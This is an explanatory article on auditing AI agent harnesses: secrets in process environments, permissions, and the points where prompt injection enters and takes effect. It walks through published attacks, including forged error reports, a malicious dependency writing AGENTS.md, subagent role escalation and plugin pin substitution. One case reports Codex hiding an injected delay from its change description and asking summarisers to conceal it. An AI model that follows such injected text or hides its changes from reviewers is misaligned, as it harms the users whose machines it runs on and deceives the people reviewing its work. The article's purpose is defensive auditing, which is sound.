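# Auditing the code around an AI agent: its secrets, its permissions and the places where prompt injection takes effect

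## What surrounds the model in an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that lets the model act. The model alone only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file, send an email or log in to anything. The surrounding program sends the model its text, holds the passwords and keys, and carries out the actions requested in the model's output. Papers on coding agents, which read, write and run software, usually call this program the harness. "Wrapper" is a plainer word that also fits agents that don't work with code.

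According to *SkVM* (2026), the wrapper manages the connection to the model, registers the tools the model may call, dispatches those calls, and controls how much of the conversation fits into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. None of this requires much code. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) prints the complete central loop of a research agent named Ark, which is 18 lines long. Commercial wrappers are far bigger, but they are still ordinary software, so a reviewer can read the code line by line and work out what it will do with a given input, which nobody can yet do with a large language model.

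### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own computer. A turn runs from the user's message to the agent's final reply, and the wrapper begins it by assembling text for the model. Codex puts in general instructions and a list of tool definitions, then a description of the sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a command may use. Next it adds instructions gathered from several sources and the name of the current folder. The user's message, which may be only one sentence, goes at the end of this long document, which the user never saw.

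The document also changes as the agent works. Wrappers load some sources only at launch and others during a session, according to *What's in Your Agent's Context* (2026), and a source may apply to all of a user's projects, to one project or to a single session. A reviewer who reads only the opening instructions will miss much of what the model receives.

The model's response is either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call. A tool call is structured text containing the name of a tool and its arguments. In one of Bolin's examples, the tool is `shell`, which runs typed commands, and the arguments contain a command to print a project's README file. Nothing happens on the computer until the wrapper parses the model's output, recognises the call and runs it.

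The wrapper can also refuse to run a tool at this point. It may ask the user for permission before it runs a sensitive tool, as *Agentic Much* (2026) notes. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) adds permission checks, policy rules and validation of the arguments. All of these checks are optional, and a wrapper without any of them completes its tasks just as well under normal conditions, so a working demonstration is no evidence that they exist.

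If the wrapper runs the call, it appends the output to the text and sends everything to the model again. Codex keeps the earlier text unchanged at the front of each new request until the conversation gets too long, when the wrapper replaces it with a condensed version. Tool output therefore stays in the model's input for later steps, so a web page fetched at step two can still influence a command at step forty. Bolin says a single turn could contain hundreds of tool calls.

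### Processes, secrets and servers

An agent usually runs a tool by starting a process, which is a running program. The new process is called a child of the process that started it. Codex's shell tool, for example, starts a new process on the user's machine for each command.

When a process starts, it receives a set of named values called environment variables. Some hold harmless settings, such as the user's preferred language, but developers also commonly use them for passwords and other secrets, to keep these out of source code. By default, a child process receives a copy of its parent's environment variables. Even a command that only lists the files in a folder therefore starts with every secret in the wrapper's environment, unless the wrapper's developer arranged to remove them.

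The word "token" has two unrelated meanings here. Language models read and write text in numbered fragments called tokens. An access token is a secret string that a program sends with a request to show that the request is allowed. The receiving service usually checks only this string, so anyone who copies it can use it. Access tokens, keys and passwords are all credentials.

Wrappers often get extra tools from outside, and many do so through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent. It may run on the same machine as the wrapper or on somebody else's. The wrapper acts as the host and runs clients that exchange messages with servers (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). Bolin's example is a server with a weather tool that takes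 a latitude and a longitude.

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, even one that only provides weather forecasts, is a program with its own access to files, networks and credentials. The protocol's specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) warns that tools "represent arbitrary code execution" and tells developers to distrust a tool's description of its own behaviour unless it comes from a trusted server. The wrapper's protections may not cover these servers. Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, and Bolin writes that MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails. An auditor who finds a sandbox in the wrapper therefore has to check which tools run inside it.

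### Why the model cannot keep data and instructions apart

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if its operator or user had written it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiting system whose developers instruct a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview, and the model follows it. The candidate had no access to the system and only had to write something it would later read.

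Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Parameterised queries solve that problem. The developer fixes the command in advance and passes the user's text separately as a value, which the database engine never interprets as a command. This works because the engine processes commands and values separately.

A language model has no such division. It receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, and both the operator's instructions and the candidate's CV are part of that sequence. Wrappers label the parts. In the interface that Codex uses, each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give to the content. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and the model has only a trained tendency to follow them. David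 C describes such methods as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that does not have one. They make injection harder but cannot rule it out.

Sources disagree about how far training can protect a model from prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks it sees against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and predicts that a maximally intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a human employee. David C expects there may never be a complete fix. Both sides still give nearly the same practical advice. OpenAI has also called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported, and recommends designing systems to limit the harm a successful manipulation can do. It compares this to a company whose software caps the refunds a customer service worker can grant, because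 customers will sometimes deceive the worker.

### The trust boundary

For someone reviewing a wrapper, the main boundary is therefore between the model and the code around it. The wrapper and its tools have the authority, since they hold the credentials and carry out the reads, writes and commands, while the model only generates proposals for these actions.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) separates the text that a coding agent reads into trusted and untrusted sources. The trusted sources are the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings. File contents, command output and configuration files that any contributor to the project can edit are untrusted. The model reads text from both groups and produces one stream of tool calls, so the paper treats every tool call as an untrusted request. A wrapper checks each call against permissions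 that it stores outside the conversation, where no text can alter them.

The boundary applies even to a model that refuses most attacks, because it is a rule for working out the consequences of misbehavior, not for predicting how often it will happen. David C writes that an injection can do as much harm as the worst that would follow from giving the attacker direct access to the tools. A reviewer can work that out from the code and the credentials alone. The same analysis covers a model that makes a destructive call by mistake, with no attacker involved.

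### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

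Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could reject file names outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject names in its own directory, but some people had legitimate access to files there. It could reject the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and somebody would have to extend the list whenever a new one appeared. He concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer who invoked it, and no way to specify which one to use for a particular write. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority induces it to use that authority for them. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name,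 and the compiler would write the file without using its own licence.

An agent's wrapper is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. It has the user's privileges, as Bouras and colleagues point out, but the model picks the names of the files and commands on which those privileges act, after reading text that strangers may have written. David C argues that this is worse than the classical case because a developer can repair a confused compiler, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". That seems right about the model, but Hardy's solution was to change which authority accompanied which request, not to make the compiler better at spotting suspicious file names. The developer of a wrapper can do the same, however easily the model is confused.

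*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, two of which apply directly to agents. Least privilege means that every program should run with only the privileges its job requires. This limits damage and shortens audits, because fewer programs could have misused a given privilege. Complete mediation means that the system should check that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up and recovery.

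Hardy's story shows why least privilege and complete mediation can't replace each other. The compiler needed to write one file but had permission to write to a whole directory. Least privilege would have protected the billing records, but not the statistics file, which the compiler did need to write and a customer could have named just as easily. Checking the write did not help either, because the operating system checked only whether the compiler had permission, not on whose behalf it was acting. Saltzer and Schroeder saw that complete mediation depends on a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. This is hard with an agent, because the wrapper can detect that the model proposed a call but can't reliably trace the call to the paragraph of input that prompted it.

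They were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. Half a century later, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber agencies, warns against the same shortcut. In one scenario, a company gives a customer-support agent broad access when the agent starts, and an attacker takes over a scheduling component that the agent uses. Because the agent relies on stored permission decisions, the attacker reaches account-management functions that should have required a fresh check for each request.

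### An agent that sorts public issues

An invented example is an agent that triages issues for a software project. The project's code is in a repository, a shared store of files and their history, on the hosting service GitHub. An issue is a bug report or a request, and people outside the project can post issues because the repository is public. The agent reads each issue, looks at the relevant code and posts a comment that classifies the issue, for instance as a bug, a duplicate or a question. Its wrapper gives the model three tools: a shell, a file reader and a tool that posts comments on issues.

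The environment of the wrapper's process holds five secrets:

| Environment variable | What it is |
| --- | --- |
| `MODEL_API_KEY` | The key that the wrapper sends with each request to the model's provider |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | An access token for the repository, which may write both issues and code |
| `CLOUD_DEPLOY_KEY` | A key for releasing software to the company's cloud servers, left over from a template that several projects share |
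| `DATABASE_URL` | The address of a database, with a password inside it |
| `CHAT_WEBHOOK` | A private web address that posts messages to the team's chat |

Nothing in this set-up is exotic, and the agent may sort issues very well. To find out what could go wrong, an auditor can start from a scheme by Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a survey that analyses coding agents by the information that influences them, the authority they have and the autonomy people give them. For a review of the wrapper, these become three questions:

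- What can reach the agent? This includes any text or file that an outsider can influence and that ends up in front of the model or the wrapper.
- What does it hold? The answer covers every credential within reach of its processes, whether or not the task needs it.
- What will the wrapper do on the model's word? Here the product's name tells an auditor little, since, as Jha and colleagues note, the same coding agent may need a person's approval for each change in one deployment and work unattended in another.

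## Where untrusted text enters and where it takes effect

A review of the issue-sorting agent can start by listing its entry points and effect points. Entry points are the places where text or files that an outsider can influence reach the model or the wrapper. Effect points are where the wrapper turns the model's output, or a file it has loaded, into a read, a write, a command or a network request. An attacker needs a path from an entry point to an effect point, so most of the work is finding these paths and choosing where to block them.

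Effect points are easier to list because code can't touch a file or a network without calling a function that does so, and a reviewer can search for those functions. Of the agent's three tools, the shell is the most dangerous, since a command can read or change any file the process can access and can also contact other machines. Whatever the file reader reads goes into the model's input, and the comment tool can then publish it on a page that anyone can open, so data can leak even if the agent has no other network access. Tool arguments also need checking, because if a wrapper builds a command by pasting in a file name that the model supplied, a tool meant only for opening files may be able to run arbitrary commands.

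Entry points take longer to find, because wrappers load a lot of text that nobody typed into the conversation. *What's in Your Agent's Context* used a language model to search the code of 12 agents for sources of text, then planted a random string in each candidate source and checked whether it turned up in the wrapper's requests to the model. It confirmed 282 sources, between 15 and 41 per agent. About a third were settings in configuration files. Some of the others are easy to overlook. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads the messages attached to the project's five latest changes, while Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Cline load the names of the project's files. An outsider who proposes a change to a public project chooses both the message and the file names, so a maintainer who has an agent review the proposal feeds both to the model before deciding whether to accept it.

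The researchers spent 40 person-hours doing this search by hand for two agents, Codex and Gemini CLI. Their automated search was faster but missed 2 of the 30 sources in Codex and 4 of the 42 in Gemini CLI. They want vendors to publish a manifest of everything a wrapper loads, like the component lists that some companies already supply with their software. Without a manifest, an auditor has to build the map from the code.

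| Entry point | Who can write to it | How it gets in | An effect to check first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue titles, descriptions and comments | Anyone with an account, if the repository is public | The wrapper copies the text into a request, or a tool fetches it | Shell commands, and comments that reveal what the agent has read |
| Web pages | The site's owner and often its visitors | A browsing or search tool returns the page | Network requests that carry private data in the address |
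| Error reports | Anyone with the monitoring service's public key | An MCP server returns the report | Shell commands that look like a repair |
| Other tool results | Whoever supplies the data behind the tool | The wrapper appends them to the model's input | The arguments of the next tool call |
| Tool descriptions | The developer of the MCP server | The wrapper adds them to the list of tools | Calls to other tools that pass private data along |
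| Instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` | Contributors, and any program that can write to the folder | The wrapper loads them automatically | Changes to source code |
| Stored memory | The agent, after it has read outside text | The wrapper loads it in later sessions | Any tool, perhaps weeks later |
| Images | Whoever made the picture or the page in a screenshot | The model reads words in the picture | Any tool, with text filters likely to miss the cause |
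| File names and change messages | Anyone who proposes a change | The wrapper lists them for the model | Posted reviews that approve bad code |
| Project settings, hooks and plugins | Contributors and plugin publishers | The wrapper reads or runs them at start-up | Commands that run before the model receives anything |

The last column can't be complete, because any text in the model's input can influence any later tool call. An agent with ten entry points for untrusted text and six tools has sixty possible combinations, and removing one tool eliminates ten of them. Each remaining combination is possible unless a developer wrote code to block it.

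### Tracing one path

Anyone with a GitHub account can write the description of a new issue. If the wrapper pastes that description into the same user message as the developer's request to classify the issue, a stranger's text arrives labelled as a user's instruction. It stays in the input while the agent works, with all three tools available.

Suppose the model generates a tool call to run a shell command. The auditor looks for code between the line that parses the call and the line that starts the process that could block the command. This wrapper has none. The new process inherits all five secrets. Its output returns to the model as a tool result, and the comment tool can post that output under the issue, where the stranger can read it.

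The auditor should write down the file and line number for each step, because an overlooked check may already block the path. To test the first half, from the untrusted text to the model, the auditor can put a harmless random string in an issue, log the wrapper's requests to the model, and see where the string appears and under which role. Tracing the second half, from the model's output to its effect, only requires reading code. Trying to get the model to issue a bad command is optional, and a refusal proves little, because different wording or a later model may give another result.

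The developer can block this path in several places. Sorting issues hardly needs a shell, so the developer could delete that tool and let the model use the file reader. If the shell stays, the wrapper can start the shell's processes without the secrets and limit comments to a fixed set of classifications. Adding a sentence to the prompt that tells the model to ignore suspicious issues is the weakest repair because it leaves every step of the path in place.

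Some paths from entry to effect span more than one session. Writing to a file is an effect, but the file also becomes a new entry point if the wrapper loads it in a later session. An auditor who stops at the first harmless-looking write can miss the rest of the path.

### Agentjacking

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running software. Websites that use it contain a public key so that visitors' browsers can report crashes. The key lets a program send reports but not read them, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish. That was a reasonable design when only human developers read the reports.

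In June 2026 the company Tenet Security described an attack on this arrangement that it calls agentjacking. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, the attacker copies a company's key from its website and sends in a forged error report, formatted to look like Sentry's advice on fixing the problem. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent fetches the reports through Sentry's MCP server, the model treats the forged advice as genuine, and the wrapper runs the attacker's code with the developer's full privileges.

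The attacker's text enters through a public reporting address, reaches the agent in a tool result, and takes effect in the shell. The key is public, the developer connected the agent to Sentry on purpose, and the agent has permission to run commands, so the attacker doesn't have to break into anything. This is why security software on the developer's machine didn't flag the attack. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* also reports that the agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data.

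Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports 2,388 exposed organisations and says that more than 100 agents acted on injected errors in controlled testing. Infosecurity Magazine gives Tenet's success rate as 85% across the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Codex and the code editor Cursor. The figure of 2,388 counts organisations with valid keys that accept forged reports, but doesn't show how many of them let an agent read those reports and run commands. Tenet also specialises in securing AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. Still, an auditor can easily check whether a given company has this path, and doesn't need the success rate to decide that it should be closed.

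Like Sentry, Cloudflare and Datadog use public keys that let any website report its errors, according to TechSpective (2026). An auditor should therefore treat everything a monitoring tool returns as text from strangers, even though the tool is legitimate and the company pays for it. The fix belongs at the effect point, so a session that has read error reports shouldn't be able to run arbitrary commands without a check outside the model.

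### The dependency that wrote an instruction file

`AGENTS.md` is a text file where a project's developers leave instructions for coding agents, such as which code style to follow or how to run the tests. Wrappers load it automatically. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test of what happens when someone other than the developers writes the file.

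NVIDIA's security testers wrote a malicious library and a small program that used it and printed a greeting. They asked Codex to change the greeting. Codex worked in an isolated environment where the agent had no internet access, but the build ran the library's code, as builds normally do. The library checked for an environment variable typical of Codex and, when it found the variable, wrote its own `AGENTS.md` into the project. It would have done nothing on an ordinary developer's machine, which makes this kind of library hard to catch in testing.

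Codex followed the new file. It inserted a five-minute delay into the program and left it out of its description of the change. In a code comment, it also asked AI summarisers not to mention the delay, to try to hide it from the people reviewing the pull request (the proposal to add the change to the project). The path ran from a library to a file write, from that file into the model's input, and then to the source code and the text that reviewers would read.

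OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack doesn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. This argument has considerable merit, because the attacker could already run code in the build environment, and such code can do plenty of harm without an agent. The library might even have edited the source file directly. But an agent can make the change fit the surrounding code and then write a harmless-sounding description of it. This matters most to teams that rely on such descriptions when they review changes.

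NVIDIA recommends pinning exact versions of dependencies, protecting the instruction file and watching for unexpected modifications. Protecting the file seems the most useful for a wrapper's developer, because it applies no matter which program changes the file. The wrapper could load the version of `AGENTS.md` that existed before the build and ask a person before accepting a newer one.

### A repository without malicious code

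A reviewer, human or AI, can miss an attack when reading a repository before running anything in it. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes a demonstration of this by Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN). The repository has ordinary setup instructions and a Python package that is designed to fail on first use. The error message contains an instruction to run an initialisation command, which starts a script. The script looks up a text record on the internet that the attacker controls and runs whatever the record contains.

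Like a helpful colleague, a coding agent follows the setup guide, and when it hits an error, it applies the suggested fix and continues. In the demonstration, the text from the record opened a connection that let the attacker type commands with the developer's privileges. None of that text was in the repository, so neither a scanner nor the model could have found it there. The attacker can also change the record at any time, and can leave it harmless until a particular victim appears.

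On the map, the entry point is the setup guide and the error message, and the effect point is the shell. But the harmful instruction enters later, from the network, and never passes through the model. A wrapper that checks each command receives a request to initialise a package, which thousands of legitimate projects also require. 0DIN recommends that agents show what a command will execute at run time, instead of judging only its literal text. That would help with a script that openly fetches and runs something, but it can't work in general, because the fetched text may not exist yet when the wrapper checks the command. Restricting what the new process can reach is more dependable, because nobody has to predict what the script will do.

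### How wrappers raise the rank of untrusted text

Models give more weight to system and user messages than to tool results, but this protects an agent only if the wrapper labels text with the right role. Wrappers often get this wrong with subagents. A subagent is a second run of the model, with a fresh input, that handles part of the main agent's task. The wrapper usually presents that part to the subagent as a user message, even if the main agent copied it word for word from a file that a stranger wrote.

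He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *When Context Gets Root*. They asked six coding agents to set up a to-do application from a repository that an attacker controlled. The attacks had 13 goals, such as stealing a key, deleting a database or opening the machine to remote control. As a baseline, they tried three known injection methods that left the injected text at the rank of a tool result. With no review of commands, Claude Code, Codex and Kimi resisted all three. Gemini CLI did worst, and one method achieved 7 of the 13 goals against it.

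When the wrapper passed the attacker's task to a subagent as a user message, the researchers achieved all 13 goals on all six agents. In one trial, GPT-5.5, running in Codex, found a request in a file to start a server with an obvious back door, recognised the back door and refused. In another, the same model, running as a subagent, received the same request as a user message and started the server.

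Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code also offer an automatic reviewer, a model that examines proposed actions and the conversation behind them. It is worth having because it blocked every baseline attack, but it relies on the same labels. In the Codex trial with the back door, the reviewer correctly rated the action as high risk but approved it on the grounds that "the user explicitly approved this exact action", although the actual user knew nothing about it.

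The count of "all 13 goals" is generous because the researchers allowed up to ten attempts at each. Without the reviewer, 31.7% of individual attempts succeeded on Claude Code, compared with 100% on Codex. Most of the failures came before a subagent received the task as a user message. After that point, the subagent completed the attack in at least 86% of cases on every agent.

The low baseline seems hard to reconcile with Tenet's 85%, which also came from text in tool results. The difference may come from how easily the models could recognise the attack. The harmful code used by He and colleagues was in plain, readable form, and the models often recognised it, while Tenet's forged reports resembled routine advice from a trusted service. If this is right, models have become fairly good at refusing visibly harmful code but are still poor at identifying who wrote the advice they read.

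Scheduled tasks and long-term goals are another mechanism besides subagents. Some wrappers let the agent set these for itself, and later send the saved text back to the model as a user message. He and colleagues achieved all 13 of their goals in each of the four such cases they tried. They also noticed that Claude Code's reviewer didn't receive the text of scheduled tasks, so an auditor should check what a reviewing model receives as well as what it decides.

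Of the 282 sources that *What's in Your Agent's Context* confirmed, 64.9% entered the model's input as system messages, the highest rank, and only 10.6% as tool results. The same kind of file can also get a different rank in different wrappers. A project's instruction file is a user message in Codex and Claude Code but a system message in Cline, OpenCode and several others. The same contributor therefore has more influence over some agents than others, and a reader can't tell this from the file.

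The researchers next looked for pairs of sources where an agent could copy text from a lower rank to a higher one, or from a temporary place to a lasting one such as a memory file. They found 1,761 candidate pairs and tested each in two runs. In the first, they put a harmless instruction in the lower source to get the agent to copy another instruction to the higher one. They then removed the original instruction and started a second run with an unrelated task. With GPT-5.5, the copied instruction reached the model in 74% of cases, and the model followed it in 58%.

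Those percentages come from requests such as running a "hello world" script, which a model has little reason to refuse. Real attacks would ask for worse things, and models would probably refuse more often. But the researchers used a simple automatic template, and a skilled attacker would put in more effort. For a review of the wrapper, the 74% is more useful because it measures whether the route exists, while the 58% depends heavily on the model and the request.

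The fix is for the wrapper to record where each piece of text came from and keep that record when it copies the text. A task that came from a file should be marked that way when it reaches the subagent, and a reviewing model should never treat it as the user's consent. An auditor can find every function that builds a request to the model, list what it places under the user and system roles, and trace each item back to its author. Newer versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline address some of the reported problems.

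### Effects that need no persuaded model

When a wrapper starts, it reads settings from the project folder, runs hooks (commands that a settings file attaches to events such as the start of a session), loads plugins and launches MCP servers, all without any output from the model. If an outsider can write to any of these, the outsider's commands may run before the model receives any text, so the model's training can't stop them.

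The clearest example is a flaw in Gemini CLI, for which Google published an advisory on 24 April 2026. It scored 10.0, the maximum on the CVSS severity scale. According to OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026), the agent could load settings and environment variables from a project's `.gemini` folder. In interactive use, someone first had to mark the project as trusted. But in headless mode, which automated jobs use because nobody is there to answer questions, Gemini CLI trusted every project folder automatically. Some of these jobs review changes proposed by the public, so an outsider could include a malicious settings folder in a proposal and the job would load it.

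The Hacker News (2026) reports that Novee Security, one of the two companies that reported the problem, found that the resulting commands ran on the host machine before the agent's sandbox had started. The sandbox itself may have been sound, so an auditor who tested only whether commands could escape from it would have missed the problem in Gemini CLI. The map should therefore include the order of events at start-up, including which files the wrapper reads, what they can cause to run, and when the protection begins.

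The same advisory covers a second flaw, which an attacker can exploit only by persuading the model. Gemini CLI's `--yolo` mode approves tool calls without asking anyone. Operators could combine it with a list of permitted commands, and Google recommended a strict list for jobs that sort public issues. But in this mode the wrapper ignored the details of the list, so an operator who permitted one harmless command had permitted every command. A reviewer who read only the settings file would have missed this, because the list looked like a sensible restriction. Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE* reports that researchers at Pillar Security found an attacker could take control of a popular repository by opening a public issue.

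Google fixed both flaws in version 0.39.1, which applies the list in `--yolo` mode and requires explicit trust in headless mode. The second change broke some automated jobs, and operators can restore the old behaviour by setting the variable `GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE`. Google tells operators who process untrusted input to harden their workflows before setting it, but some will probably skip the hardening. Besides the version number, an auditor therefore also has to check whether a job sets this variable and whose files it processes.

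Plugins can produce the same effect more simply. PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, ran any Python file in a project's plugin folder as soon as its plugin system started, without checking who had written the file. Untrusted text could therefore enter through the folder and take effect when the plugin loader ran it. Rapid7 lists versions before 1.6.78 as vulnerable.

When an MCP server runs on the user's own machine, the settings contain the command that launches it. OX Security, a security company, examined an agent called GPT Researcher that let users supply this command through its interface. Any command they entered ran, even if it failed to start a working server and the user got an error, the company's researchers told ITPro in *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*.

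OX traced the behaviour to Anthropic's original MCP code and called it a flaw in the protocol's design. Anthropic replied that this isn't a valid vulnerability, because changing the settings file requires the user's explicit permission. The two sides seem to have different situations in mind. Anthropic's answer fits a developer who edits a file on their own laptop, where they already have the right to run commands, but not a web service that accepts settings from its customers and runs the commands on its own server. The developer of such a service has to restrict the launch commands, and Anthropic has since updated its policy to say that developers are responsible for this. An auditor should find every way a launch command can reach the wrapper and determine who controls the text.

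Hooks are attractive to attackers because they persist. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, reports that malware of the Shai-Hulud family has added hooks to Claude Code's settings so that it runs again whenever a session starts. Removing the infected package doesn't remove the hook, which is in a different file. A prompt injection can also add a hook if the agent can edit its own configuration. *What's in Your Agent's Context* reports that 10 of its 12 agents could do this in a mode that skips human approval, while Claude Code and Aider still asked. One successful injection can therefore add commands that run at every start without further action by the model. Write access to the wrapper's settings deserves the same caution as shell access.

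### Plugin4Shell

A careful team may allow only reviewed plugins. To keep a plugin from changing after review, a marketplace can pin it by recording the exact version that passed. Git, a version control program, identifies each version by a hash, a long string computed from its contents, so a pin should guarantee that users get the reviewed code.

In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed that the pin didn't guarantee that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot or Gemini CLI would get the reviewed version. It named the flaw Plugin4Shell. All four asked Git for the pinned version but never checked which version they had received, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). In three of them, Git could supply a branch (a named line of development) instead of the reviewed version, because some hosting services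 let developers give a branch a name that looks like a hash. Gemini CLI had a different weakness with the same result.

Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so when a marketplace moved its pin to a new version, the substituted code reached people who had installed the plugin long before, without their doing anything. It ran with whatever access the agent had.

An attacker must control the plugin's repository. AIR argues that gaining control is not very hard, citing its own earlier research. In one experiment, a plugin it built spread to more than 26,000 agents before it was removed. In another study, it found 925 skills (packaged instructions for agents) that someone had taken over from their original maintainers and that had reached 134,000 agents. These figures are evidence that takeovers happen, but not that anyone has used Plugin4Shell in a real attack.

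Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft hadn't released a fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings. GitHub pointed out that its platform rejects branch names that imitate hashes, but the researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere, according to ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. Google had retired Gemini CLI and didn't plan to fix it, so existing installations remain vulnerable.

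The wrapper is missing a short check that would compare the active version's hash with the pinned hash after the download and block the plugin from loading if they differ. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* says that no marketplace can fix the flaw, because the agent resolves the version on the user's machine. An auditor can look for this comparison in the code that installs plugins, then confirm that the code for background updates performs it too.

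## Secrets in the process environment

The issue-sorting agent's shell commands inherit all five of the wrapper's secrets. Even a command that searches code receives a database password, though nobody decided it should. Programs have relied on inherited variables for decades, for instance to find other installed software, and the operating system has no way to distinguish a secret from an ordinary setting.

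### How a secret gets in

On a developer's own machine, a secret often starts in the shell profile, a file of commands that the shell runs when a terminal opens. OpenAI's help page tells Mac and Linux users to add a line to this file that sets `OPENAI_API_KEY`. From there the key spreads in steps:

1. The developer opens a terminal, and its shell runs the profile and puts the key in its own environment.
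2. The developer starts the agent from that terminal, so the wrapper gets a copy of the shell's environment.
3. The wrapper runs a command that the model proposed, perhaps to test the project's code, and this process gets a copy of the wrapper's environment.
4. The test program loads a library that a stranger wrote. The library runs inside the test program and can read the key.

The copies are independent, so deleting the line from the profile doesn't affect programs that are already running, and a child process that deletes its own copy doesn't delete its parent's.

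Many projects also keep secrets in a `.env` file, a text file with a name and a value on each line. The operating system doesn't load these files, so the wrapper or one of its libraries has to. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, reads one from the current folder and one from its own settings folder, and can also import missing keys from the user's shell profile. Its secrets can therefore depend on the folder it was started in, and an auditor who tests it in an empty folder may miss some.

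Claude Code can also take variables from its settings files. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, it writes them into its process environment, where they replace values from the shell. Teams usually store one of these files with the project's code, so every contributor receives any secret in it. A running session picks up new values when somebody saves the file, but removing a value only takes effect at the next launch, so a team that finds a key in the file has to delete it and restart its agents.

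A continuous integration (CI) service, such as GitHub Actions, runs tests and other automated jobs when something changes in a repository. The team stores secrets in the service's settings, and a job's definition makes some of them available as environment variables on the runner, the machine that runs the job. According to Microsoft, these may include a GitHub token, cloud credentials and tokens for publishing software packages.

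When a job runs code from the repository, OpenAI's *Environment variables* advises setting `CODEX_API_KEY` for one command rather than for the whole job. If the key is available to the whole job, installation scripts and tests can read it before the agent starts. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's cloud service avoids part of this problem by removing secrets after setup, before the agent begins work.

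A container packages a program with the files it needs and isolates it from the rest of the machine. Its definition can also set environment variables, and anyone who can read the definition can read their values. Docker's *Managing Secrets* describes an alternative for Docker Agent, the company's own wrapper, in which each secret arrives as a file in `/run/secrets/`. Child processes don't automatically inherit a file's contents, but the agent's file reader may still be able to open the file.

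### Secrets outside the environment

The inventory includes files as well as environment variables, because command-line programs often save a login to a file so that the user doesn't have to repeat it. Codex keeps its login in `auth.json` by default, although OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* also lists the operating system's keychain as an option. Docker Agent can store keys in a plain-text file that only the file's owner may read. That keeps out other users of the machine, but an agent normally runs under the owner's account and can therefore read the file too.

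An ignore list may not stop all of an agent's tools from reading a file. According to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor reads .env files by default*, Cursor leaves `.env` files out of its search index, but its agent can still read them. Adding the files to a stricter list, `.cursorignore`, blocks the agent's file-reading tool, but its terminal and MCP tools can still open them. An auditor should find out which tools apply a given list before counting it as a control.

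Some access doesn't involve a readable secret. A Unix socket is a connection point, named like a file, through which programs on one machine exchange requests. An SSH agent, for example, holds a developer's login keys and uses them for any program that is allowed to connect to its socket, without revealing the keys. Access to Docker's socket usually gives control over the whole machine, because a program that can start containers can start one with access to the machine's files. OpenAI's sample configuration for Codex uses Docker's socket as its example of an allowed connection, so it is worth checking whether a team has copied that line.

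Cloud servers often have a metadata service, a network address that supplies temporary credentials to programs on that server. Any process that can reach this address can obtain credentials, even if the environment contains no cloud key. An auditor should test whether the agent's tools can reach it and ask the cloud administrator which role the server has.

Logs and saved conversations are easy to overlook because nobody put a secret there on purpose. If a command prints a password, the wrapper sends the output to the model and may also save it. Codex saves session transcripts by default, and it can also export records of its activity to a log server if an operator enables this. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, these records omit the text of user prompts unless the operator asks for it, but include a snippet of each tool's output. The printed password would be in the tool output,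 so omitting the prompts wouldn't protect it.

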